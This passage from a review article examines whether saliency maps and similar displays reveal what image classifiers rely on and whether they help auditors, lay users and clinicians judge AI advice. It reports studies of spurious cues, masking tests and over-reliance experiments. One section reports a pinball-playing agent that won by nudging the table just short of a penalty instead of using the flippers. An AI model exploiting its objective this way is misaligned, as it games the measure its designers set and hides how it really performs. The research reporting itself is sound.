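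These cases often appear alongside the story of a skin cancer classifier that supposedly treated a ruler in the photograph as a sign of cancer, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. The usual source is *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018). The story is plausible, but in the usual version no map revealed the ruler, and nobody removed the ruler to test the classifier. The story is a good example of a spurious signal, but it isn't evidence that maps can find one.

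### What game-playing agents look at

Networks that play video games are easier to test, because researchers can change the game and see what the agent does. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an agent that was better than people at a pinball game. After long training, its maps highlighted the high-scoring targets but not the flippers, the small levers a player uses to hit the ball. Recordings of the games showed that this was because the agent never used the flippers. It steered the ball by nudging the table just gently enough to avoid a penalty, a tactic that would probably end the game on a real machine.

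The recordings confirm how the agent played, so the discovery is real, and the maps showed the researchers where to look. But the maps came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that keeps only positive contributions. Sixt and colleagues found that such maps can look nearly the same whatever output they are supposed to explain, so they are weak evidence of why the agent chose one action over another.

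The same researchers studied Breakout, in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so the ball gets behind it and hits many bricks. The share of relevance on the tunnel grew during training, which the researchers took as a sign that the agent had learned this strategy. Gradient maps of the same agents showed no weight on the tunnel.

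In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested the idea that an agent learns to aim at tunnels. They trained their own agent and used gradient maps and two methods that blur or hide parts of the screen. If an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, its map should highlight a tunnel wherever it is. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became fainter on the map if it moved left and brighter if it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

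The maps may have been faithful despite this result. The agent may have learned to respond to one part of the screen, in which case a faithful map would change when the tunnel moved. The mistake would then be in people's interpretation of the map, that the agent was "aiming at tunnels".

Two further tests used Amidar, a game in which the player travels along a grid of paths and avoids enemies. People watching the maps thought enemies became brighter as they came closer. But over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and brightness were weak, and they were positive for some enemies and negative for others. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations were close to zero (between −0.063 and 0.039), so the pattern people thought they saw was not there.

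The maps also often highlighted the score displayed on the screen, which a player does not need. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, such as fixing it or replacing it with random values. The agent then did worse, by varying amounts, so the maps had correctly identified an unexpected cue. But the score's brightness on the maps stayed almost the same under all four changes, and its correlation with the loss of reward was between 0.041 and 0.274. The maps could not show how the agent used the score or how much harm a change would do.

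Researchers rarely run experiments to test the claims they base on saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those three the evidence was more maps from more games. Some claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

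*Understanding RL Vision*, by Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), shows how factorised activations can lead to a better test. Their agent played CoinRun, a game in which it must avoid hazards and reach a coin. The researchers labelled some factors as recognisable objects, such as buzzsaws and enemies. To check these labels, they edited the network's weights to make the agent blind to one type of hazard, then counted its failures by cause. An agent blind to buzzsaws ran into them far more often. This edit removes the cue inside the network, so it avoids the problem of unnatural pictures.

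### When maps agree with experts, and when they don't

Researchers often report that a map matches what doctors would mark. *Fast automated detection of COVID-19 from medical images using convolutional neural networks* reports a correlation of 0.976 between the centres of the regions marked by Grad-CAM and the centres marked by experts. Such agreement suggests that the model found its evidence in the right place, but it doesn't show what that evidence was. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which the heatmaps marked areas that radiologists also considered important, yet the researchers still found signs that the model was relying on differences between datasets.

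The most thorough comparison of this kind is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, by Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022). They compared seven kinds of map with outlines that radiologists had drawn around signs of disease, and had other radiologists draw their own outlines to see how well people agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them matched the original outlines significantly less well than the other radiologists did. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for signs that were small or had complicated shapes.

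A poor match between a map and a radiologist's outline can be the fault of the map, the model, or neither. Grad-CAM works on a coarse grid, so it cannot trace a small spot accurately even if the network used that spot. But if the network used a tube next to the spot, an accurate map would match the outline just as badly. Neither is at fault if the network recognises an enlarged heart from its left and right edges. A faithful map would then mark two thin strips, while the radiologist outlines the whole heart. Saporta and colleagues' results are a good reason not to use these maps to show a doctor exactly where a disease is, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the maps reflect the network.

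### Hiding the lungs

Researchers can test whether a model needs the right region without using a saliency map, by hiding that region. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from a Spanish hospital. They trained networks to recognise five conditions from whole images, images with the lungs blacked out, or images with everything except the lungs blacked out. In some versions they hid or kept a rectangle around the lungs, so that the outline of the lungs would not provide clues.

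Even networks given images without the rectangle around the lungs did well. Their lowest score was 0.74, for pneumonia, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A simple model that used only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia, so the rest of the image must have contained further clues. A radiology resident who looked at images without the lungs found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, and one of those was an enlarged heart, which was still visible.

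These results show that shortcuts were available, but a network trained on whole images might not use them. The researchers therefore also tested networks trained on whole images with masked ones. For all five conditions, these networks did better without the lungs than with only the lungs. Some of the lungs-only scores were close to or below chance. The masked images' unnatural look may explain part of the drop, and some signs of disease lie just outside the lungs. Scores were much better with the whole rectangle visible. Even so, a network that mainly used the lungs should not do better without them than with them alone.

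The researchers then made maps with SHAP. For one patient with an enlarged heart, the map marked both the heart and a pacemaker. The map was useful here because a pacemaker is an obvious shortcut once someone sees it. On images without the lungs, the maps marked areas near the edge with nothing recognisable in them. Sourget and colleagues suggest that some shortcuts may be noise from a particular scanner, which a map of a single image might not reveal.

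The second part of the study used photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors check these for glaucoma by looking at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The networks seemed sound at first, scoring 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 or less with it hidden. The researchers then slightly enlarged the visible area, but only in the pictures with glaucoma. The score of the network trained on discs alone rose to a perfect 1.0, so it was apparently using the size of the visible area. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of glaucoma, and doctors instead compare the disc with the hollow at its centre.

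A saliency map would not reveal this fault. SHAP marked the disc, among other areas, and a doctor would approve of that. The test with enlarged areas shows that a network can use the right region and still measure the wrong thing, and that hiding the region will not always detect this either. That test used networks trained on masked pictures, so it does not prove that the network trained on whole photographs made the same mistake.

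### A heatmap as a warning to the operator

The cases so far concern auditors, but an operator wants to know whether the map looks different when an answer is wrong. There is some evidence that it can. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) covers four algorithms that classify polyps, small growths in the bowel, as benign or premalignant. The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps for 2,133 images of 376 polyps and measured how much of each heatmap lay on the polyp.

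For all four algorithms, answers were more often right when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. Each additional percentage point multiplied the odds of a right answer by between 1.013 and 1.039. The best algorithm was right for 79% of the images. From that starting point, having 30 more percentage points of the heatmap on the polyp would correspond to an accuracy of about 85%. The heatmap is therefore a useful hint about whether this algorithm is right, but many answers with a well-placed heatmap will still be wrong.

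The share of the polyp covered by the heatmap was less informative. The best algorithm was right more often when its heatmap covered less of the polyp, perhaps because it relied on small, telling details. Another algorithm showed the opposite relationship, though it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An operator who expects a good heatmap to cover the whole polyp would therefore misjudge the best of the four algorithms.

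Thijssen and colleagues suggest that doctors could move the camera and try again when the heatmap is mostly beside the polyp, but they did not test whether this helps. A blurred or badly lit image might cause both a misplaced heatmap and a wrong answer, in which case a better image would help for reasons unrelated to the heatmap. The four algorithms were also weak. About 93% of the polyps were premalignant, so a program that always answered "premalignant" would have been right more often than any of them, though useless to a doctor. The relationship between heatmap position and accuracy might be different for a better algorithm.

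### The maps that nobody reports

These discoveries don't show how often maps expose faults in practice. To work that out, we would need to know how many faulty models people had examined with maps, including those whose maps looked fine. Suppose the published record contains six faults that maps exposed. Those six reports would look the same whether people had examined six faulty models and caught every fault, or examined 60 and missed nine out of ten.

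Researchers have little reason to write about an inspection in which they found no fault, and often they cannot know whether they missed one. The padding around the aeroplanes is a rare exception, because the same team missed the fault when they inspected the maps by hand and later found it with SpRAy. Without SpRAy, the inspection by hand would have counted as evidence that the network was sound.

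The published cases also leave out false alarms. If a map marks a tag but a test shows that removing the tag changes nothing, there is no striking fault to publish. The known cases also mostly involve cues that people easily recognise, such as a copyright notice, a letter or a pacemaker. Real models could rely just as often on scanner noise or the size of an optic disc without those cases appearing in the published record.

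## Experiments on whether maps help people judge a model

Published success stories leave out the faults that people missed, but these can be counted in an experiment. Experimenters know which of a model's outputs are right, so they can show a display to many people and record how often it leads them to the right conclusion. The results depend a good deal on the task.

### Three ways to measure the effect of a display

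The simplest method is to ask people how far they trust a model or its maps. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) asked 65 people about maps from networks trained in different ways. Participants found the maps from the researchers' own training method more trustworthy. Such ratings measure plausibility but cannot show whether the network deserved the trust, which matters because a display that raises trust in a bad model does harm.

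A second method is to ask people to predict what the model will do with a new input. Anyone who understands a model should be able to say where it will fail, and a prediction, unlike a trust rating, can be right or wrong. This task is close to an auditor's job. To study operators, experimenters instead present the model's output as advice and count how many right and wrong outputs people accept.

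Experiments should measure both how often people accept an AI's right outputs and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the help of an AI that is right on 80 of them. Rejecting a wrong output then always gives the right answer. Without a map, people accept 85% of the right outputs and 60% of the wrong ones. With a map, they accept 90% of the right outputs and 80% of the wrong ones.

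| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All outputs accepted | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Right final answers | 68 + 8 = 76 | 72 + 4 = 76 |

People accept more outputs with the map, but their final accuracy is 76% with or without it, below the 80% they would have reached by accepting everything. Their trust calibration is worse with the map in both senses. The overall acceptance rate rises from 80%, which matched the AI's accuracy, to 88%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong outputs, which shows how well people tell them apart, shrinks from 25 points to 10.

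Accuracy can also make a display look better than it is. If the map had raised both acceptance rates by 5 points, to 90% and 65%, final accuracy would have risen to 79%, although people would have been no better at spotting mistakes. In a yes-or-no task, anything that makes people more likely to accept the AI's answers, by the same amount whether those answers are right or wrong, will raise accuracy as long as the AI is right more than half the time.

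People who accept an AI's answer aren't always relying on it, since they may have reached the same answer alone. Raees and Papangelis therefore describe two measures that require asking for the person's own answer first. The first is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI is right, and the second is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the people in the example would have been right alone in 50 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and never change an answer that matches the AI's. Without the map, they correctly switch in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and correctly keep their own answer in 8 of 12 (67%). With the map, they correctly switch in 22 of 30 (73%) and correctly keep their own answer in 4 of 12 (33%).

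### Predicting what a network will do

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar training pictures with the network's answers. Half also saw saliency maps of those 12 pictures, made with layer-wise relevance propagation. Nobody saw a map of the test photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples.

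The group with maps predicted the network's answer correctly in 60.7% of cases and the group without maps in 55.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = 0.045). The maps had no measurable effect on people's confidence.

Participants in both groups overestimated the network. They predicted that it would be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen many difficult photographs and it was right in only 42.9%. Even with maps, people correctly predicted only 43.8% of the animals it missed and 49.2% of its false detections. The published averages imply that people without maps predicted about 30% and 45%, and that nearly all of the maps' benefit came from cases where the network was wrong. That would be encouraging for auditors, but Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design does not support firm conclusions about each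 type of case separately.

The maps also changed which features people thought the network used. Features that a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, made up 83.9% of those named by people with maps, compared with 54.6% for people without them. People with maps less often mentioned the background, colour or contrast. A network can also depend on contrast, which no map can highlight, so the maps may have drawn attention away from some real causes of error. Maps for animals the network overlooked were nearly blank, so they gave people little idea of what had gone wrong.

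In 2022, Colin and colleagues ran a larger comparison of several kinds of map on three classifiers. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that Grad-CAM helped people predict the output of one classifier but not the other two. Mathematical scores for faithfulness did not indicate which maps would be useful to people.

Kares and colleagues then compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and LIME in their own study of 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Each participant saw one kind of map. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they looked at three pictures with maps, estimated how often the network was right for that class, and predicted which of six further pictures it would classify correctly. The table also includes the deletion test, one of the study's seven mathematical metrics.

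| Map | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 3.22 | 0.127 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 3.19 | 0.069 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 3.27 | 0.128 |

Trust and satisfaction with the maps did not differ significantly between the groups. Grad-CAM led to better estimates of accuracy than both other methods and to fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but its advantage over Guided Backpropagation in predictions was not significant. Guided Backpropagation had the best result on four of the seven metrics, and Grad-CAM on only two. Neither the trust ratings nor the metrics would therefore have led someone to choose Grad-CAM, although it helped people most.

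Grad-CAM's advantage may come partly from how the researchers displayed its map. They laid it over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME map and missing behind the Guided Backpropagation map. All participants saw the original picture directly above the map, but the LIME and Guided Backpropagation groups had to match the map to the picture by eye.

Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose maps scored better on the metrics. This held for two of the three methods with the deletion test, and for two with a measure of how much of the map fell on the object. For several other metrics, better scores accompanied worse estimates. There were only 12 classes, so a few unusual ones could have produced these relationships. Kares and colleagues tentatively suggest Guided Backpropagation for audits, where faithfulness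 matters most, although they call the evidence inconclusive. The randomisation tests and the proof that this method partly redraws the image are strong reasons against that suggestion.

All participants saw maps, so the study cannot show that any of the three methods is better than showing no map. People who saw only the photographs might have made as few wrong predictions, or fewer. Trust was similar across the three methods, but all three may have raised or lowered it by the same amount.

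### Trust over a series of cases

The same limitation applies to a larger study of trust calibration. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the United Kingdom an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Every assessment included a melanoma likelihood score, a reliability score and an Integrated Gradients map. Participants rated their trust in each output and estimated its accuracy on scales from 0 to 100, and those with the best estimates earned a bonus. They did not have to accept or reject any of the outputs.

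The researchers gave five groups different introductions. The first group received no examples, the second saw confident outputs, the third saw unconfident outputs, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each and was told that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the output and the map, even though the lesion was the same. The lesions came in five sets, and the AI was right more often in some sets than in others.

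Ventura and colleagues measured calibration by comparing each person's ratings with six benchmarks, such as the share of that person's 15 cases in which the AI was right. Only the disclosure of limitations reliably changed how well calibrated people's ratings were during the task. Compared with the group without examples, it changed the calibration of trust ratings on three of the six benchmarks and of accuracy estimates on four. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no reliable effect. The researchers call the differences inconsistent, so their results do not establish that disclosure brings trust to the right level.

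Participants' calibration did not measurably improve over the 15 cases. This is only weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because the statistical models of calibration over time did not give reliable estimates. The participants also never found out the true diagnoses, so they had little to learn from.

The set of lesions people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, while the introduction added only about 3%. The researchers infer that people noticed how good the outputs were, but part of the effect is arithmetic. If everyone rated every output 70, trust would be 10 points too high for a set in which the AI was right 60% of the time and 10 points too low for a set in which it was right 80% of the time. The set would then explain all of the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed how good the outputs were. The set explained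 only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves.

Ventura and colleagues averaged each person's ratings over the cases, so their study mainly measures overall trust, not whether people trusted the right outputs more than the wrong ones. Because everyone saw a map, the study also cannot show whether the map improved, worsened or did not affect calibration.

### Comparing the map with the answer alone

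Experiments that include a group with the AI's answer but no map have had mixed results. Müller (2024) reports in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* that Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that saliency maps did not make people more accurate, and that people could accept wrong outputs uncritically. *HIVE* (2021) compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to produce their own explanations. People who saw an explanation generally believed the output was right, which the study attributes to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

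Müller's review covers 68 experiments on saliency maps for images. Maps improved people's performance in some of them, but often had no effect or made performance worse. The task affected the results much more than the choice of map method, which mattered surprisingly little. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the AI, for example by predicting its output, than when they had to classify the image themselves with the AI's help. Maps usually helped with judging the AI only when its output was wrong, and with classifying the image only when the AI's output was right.

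These results are more encouraging for auditors than for operators. Auditors look for a model's mistakes, and maps can help with that, as they apparently did in Alqaraawi and colleagues' experiment. Operators mainly need help when the model's output is wrong, and the benefit tends to disappear in those cases.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of the explanation. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one picture of a pattern is missing. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either an occlusion heatmap or a written explanation. They could change their answer each time.

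| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, whereas the explanation raised only their confidence. These figures combine heatmaps with written explanations, so they don't show the effect of heatmaps alone.

A second experiment tested different kinds of AI help separately, with 100 people in five groups. The AI was right for six of the ten puzzles. People without any help solved 24.6%, and the four groups with AI help solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group with heatmaps did not do significantly better than the group that saw only the answer. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but the results show no sign of a large one.

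### Factor displays

The evidence for bar charts is similar. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to approve or reject loan applications. The AI was a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, rather than a neural network. One group decided without AI, one saw the AI's output with its confidence and overall accuracy, and four also saw an explanation, which for one group was a SHAP bar chart. After eight practice cases with feedback, each person decided eight more, of which the AI got five right.

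Cau and Spano expected the bar chart to lead to the most accurate decisions, but it did not improve accuracy significantly. The p-value was 0.035, above the stricter limit of 0.01 they had set because they were testing several hypotheses, so a small benefit is still possible. Some participants found the chart clear, while others wanted to know why a factor had the weight it did, which a bar chart of attributions cannot show.

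The AI's stated confidence had a much stronger effect. People were far more likely to follow a confident output. Confidence was a poor guide in these eight cases, because the researchers had chosen them so that the AI was right in two of the four where it was confident and three of the four where it was not.

A display can also break down an output by the source of the data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. A language model gave an overall verdict based on photographs and technical specifications, and it was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and the specifications alone. Half of the participants saw short written reasons for the verdicts. The two separate verdicts resemble a factor display with two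 factors, although they had no attribution weights.

| Display | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| With a written reason | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| With separate verdicts and reasons | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

People with the fullest display gave more right answers, mainly because they accepted more of the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. The first two columns differ by 12 points in both the top and bottom rows. Even with the fullest display, people scored below the 75% they would have achieved by always agreeing with the AI.

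Showing participants the separate verdicts affected how often they accepted the overall verdict only when the separate verdicts agreed with each other. Acceptance then rose from 70.8% to 80.0% for right overall verdicts, and from 62.5% to 75.0% for wrong ones. When the separate verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants had no good reason to treat agreement as confirmation, because the researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall verdict was right equally often whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. All three verdicts also came from the same language model, which can make the same mistake each time.

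The model produced each verdict in a separate run, so the two partial verdicts show its output given each source alone. They may not show how it combined the sources to reach the overall verdict. The display may therefore be unfaithful, as a saliency map can be.

### Why people accept more of everything

A map shows which parts of the input influenced the network but adds no new evidence about the case. An operator who cannot tell whether a lesion is malignant will still not know after seeing the map. To catch a mistake by the network, the operator has to know what the highlighted part should look like, and someone who knows that may not need the map. Mishra and colleagues give a similar explanation for their own results.

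The map of a wrong output can also look reasonable. The network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one had used the fretboard, which is a sensible feature to use. If a map marks the right object whether the answer is right or wrong, it reassures people in both cases. Some of the reassurance may come from having any explanation at all. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deceptive reviews, in which highlighted words increased people's trust in the AI even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.

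Explanations may also distract people from the case they are judging. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who could see how a model worked were less likely to notice its large errors, apparently because they focused on the model's reasoning.

If this account is right, explanations should help when people can use them to check the answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Cohen and colleagues' third experiment also fits this account. In it, 80 people answered logic questions from an American law school admission test with help from an AI that was again right in 60% of cases. When the AI gave a written explanation, people accepted 89.2% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its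 wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only its answer. People can follow a written argument and find the faulty step, whereas a heatmap over a visual puzzle marks the pictures that mattered but gives no rule to check.

### Answering before seeing the AI's output

One remedy for over-reliance on AI is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This is a cognitive forcing function, an interruption meant to make people think before they accept advice. Ventura and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interruptions reduced over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* concludes from the same research that the interruptions reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least for single decisions. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that helped people rely on AI appropriately, and feature-based explanations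 among those that had no effect.

People who answer before seeing the AI's answer can notice a disagreement and have reason to look again. Those who see the AI's answer first may never work out their own. But answering first can also make people stubborn. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on the five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. This resistance protects confident people only when their first answer is right.

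Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* describes a study with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments of whether psychiatric patients would become violent, especially among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome.

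Studies usually measure reliance by asking people for their own answer before showing them the model's output. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 did this, which may have reduced the over-reliance they were trying to measure. In a workplace where the output and its map appear as soon as the case opens, people may accept more wrong outputs than participants did in these experiments.

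## Studies of clinicians and other trained operators

Clinicians can often tell whether a highlighted region is medically relevant, but most lay participants cannot. If lay people accept wrong outputs because they don't know enough to check them, saliency maps should help clinicians more. But a clinician who can recognise a fracture may not need a map to find it, and may pay little attention to one.

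### Heatmaps from biased models

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether heatmaps keep a faulty model from misleading clinicians. They showed 457 clinicians descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. The clinicians judged two cases without AI predictions and six with them, according to the news site McKnight's Senior Living. Three of the predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw only the predictions.

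Healthcare Dive, another news site, gives the changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI, which was 73.0%. They imply the following accuracies.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 64.0% |

The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, and this difference was not statistically significant. Each group saw almost 700 biased predictions, so the experiment would probably have detected a large benefit.

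According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant regions, so the clinicians had a visible warning. They may not have recognised it, or they may have blamed the heatmap method. A misplaced mark also doesn't reveal the right diagnosis, so a clinician who rejects a prediction has to rely on their own judgement. Even someone who spotted every biased prediction would probably have returned only to about 73% accuracy.

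Clinicians using the biased model were slightly more accurate with heatmaps than without, so the heatmaps did not make them easier to mislead. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions. Someone who used the model every day would have more chances to notice that its heatmaps kept marking the same irrelevant places.

### Marks on chest X-rays

Two other experiments used marks that were much neater than a typical heatmap. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 222 physicians written advice on chest X-rays, some of which had a mark showing where the suggested condition was. All of the advice was correct, and the researchers told the physicians that it came from either an AI or an experienced radiologist.

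The marks improved the accuracy of internal and emergency medicine physicians by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and that of radiologists by 3.41% (p = 0.120). Only the first result is statistically significant, but the two effects are fairly similar in size, so the difference is weak evidence that expertise changes the benefit. On the most difficult X-ray, the marks seemed to help radiologists considerably too. The marks had little effect on either group's confidence, but radiologists became more confident when they thought the advice came from an AI, by 0.32 points on a seven-point scale.

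Because the advice was always right, the experiment cannot show whether marks help people reject bad advice.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review by Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), includes an experiment that also tested wrong advice. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians each judged eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's own.

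| Advice | Right diagnoses with boxes | Right diagnoses with example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All cases | 75.7% | 70.7% |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the difference was not significant, but there were too few such cases to rule out some harm. Physicians with either display reached the correct diagnosis in only about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice. The advice was correct about 75% of the time, so physicians with boxes did barely better than if they had accepted all of it.

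Physicians also considered the advice for less time with boxes, about 19 seconds compared with 23 seconds with example X-rays. They moved towards the advice more quickly with boxes whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they were checking it less. They did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful, so asking their opinion would not have revealed the effect.

When the advice was right, radiologists benefited from getting boxes rather than examples only if the AI stated low confidence, while the other physicians benefited only if it stated high confidence. The researchers had chosen the confidence figures at random, regardless of whether the advice was right. Radiologists were better at noticing the quality of the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.39 points for the other physicians.

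All participants saw either boxes or examples, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better than advice alone. Three radiologists, rather than a neural network, prepared the boxes to look realistic, so the boxes had no connection to how a model works. Real saliency maps are usually less tidy, and physicians may accept them less readily.

### Radiographers and Grad-CAM

Radiographers take X-rays, and some in the United Kingdom also write the diagnostic reports. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers with Grad-CAM heatmaps from a real network. The network had done well in the laboratory but was right for only 12 of the 21 examinations in this study. Each participant received three random examinations, each with at least two images. They judged every image first without its heatmap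 and then with it. After seeing all the images in an examination, they were shown the network's diagnosis and confidence, and judged the examination as a whole.

| Cases | Alone | After the heatmap | After the network's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury or disease present, students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Injury or disease present, qualified | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |
| Network right, all participants | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
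| Network wrong, all participants | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

On examinations with an injury or disease, the heatmap significantly lowered participants' average accuracy from about 66% to 58%. Accuracy then rose to 72% once they knew the network's diagnosis. Part of this rise may have come from participants judging whole examinations at the end instead of single images, since a fracture that is invisible from one angle can be obvious from another. The earlier fall is easier to interpret because participants judged the same image before and after seeing the heatmap.

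Students were more easily influenced than qualified radiographers. They said the heatmap had changed their mind in 23.5% of cases, compared with 14.3% for the radiographers. After the network's diagnosis, the figures were 32.7% and 19.3%. Average trust in AI fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale in both groups, which was reasonable given how often the network was wrong. The setting was far from clinical, as forty people took part on a mobile phone and only three on a diagnostic workstation.

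An earlier study by the same team suggests why misplaced heatmaps may not work as a warning. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) recruited 12 radiographers who write diagnostic reports. The network's diagnosis matched the group's majority view in 26 of 30 examinations. But in 45.8% of the cases where a radiographer saw an abnormality, the heatmap marked none of the areas they had identified, and in only 22.2% did it mark all of them. Many of the misplaced heatmaps therefore probably accompanied correct diagnoses.

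Suppose a network is right in 90 cases out of 100, and its heatmap is misplaced in 40 of those 90 and in 8 of the 10 cases where it is wrong. Misplaced heatmaps are then more common when the network is wrong (80%) than when it is right (about 44%). Yet an operator who rejected every output with a misplaced heatmap would reject 40 right answers to catch 8 wrong ones. Experts who have seen many such false alarms have good reason to ignore the heatmap.

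The 12 radiographers trusted the AI more when its heatmap agreed with their own view (correlation about 0.5). But they said the AI's feedback would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 responses, and that it might in another 35. Rarely changing a diagnosis protects experts from bad advice, but it also keeps them from benefiting from good advice.

### What a map adds to the AI's answer

An experiment on saliency maps has to separate the effect of the map from the effect of the AI's answer. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describe a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 MRI scans. The surgeons were right in 82.5% of cases working alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The 0.8-point gain from adding the maps was not significant. If every surgeon judged every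 scan, it amounts to about seven more correct decisions out of 875.

Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026), in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, also showed the AI's answer before its explanation. Ten radiologists judged how far lung cancer had spread in three patients each. They gave their own assessment, saw an AI recommendation, and then saw a heatmap, a plot of more abstract features or a decision tree. They could revise their assessment after the recommendation and again after the explanation.

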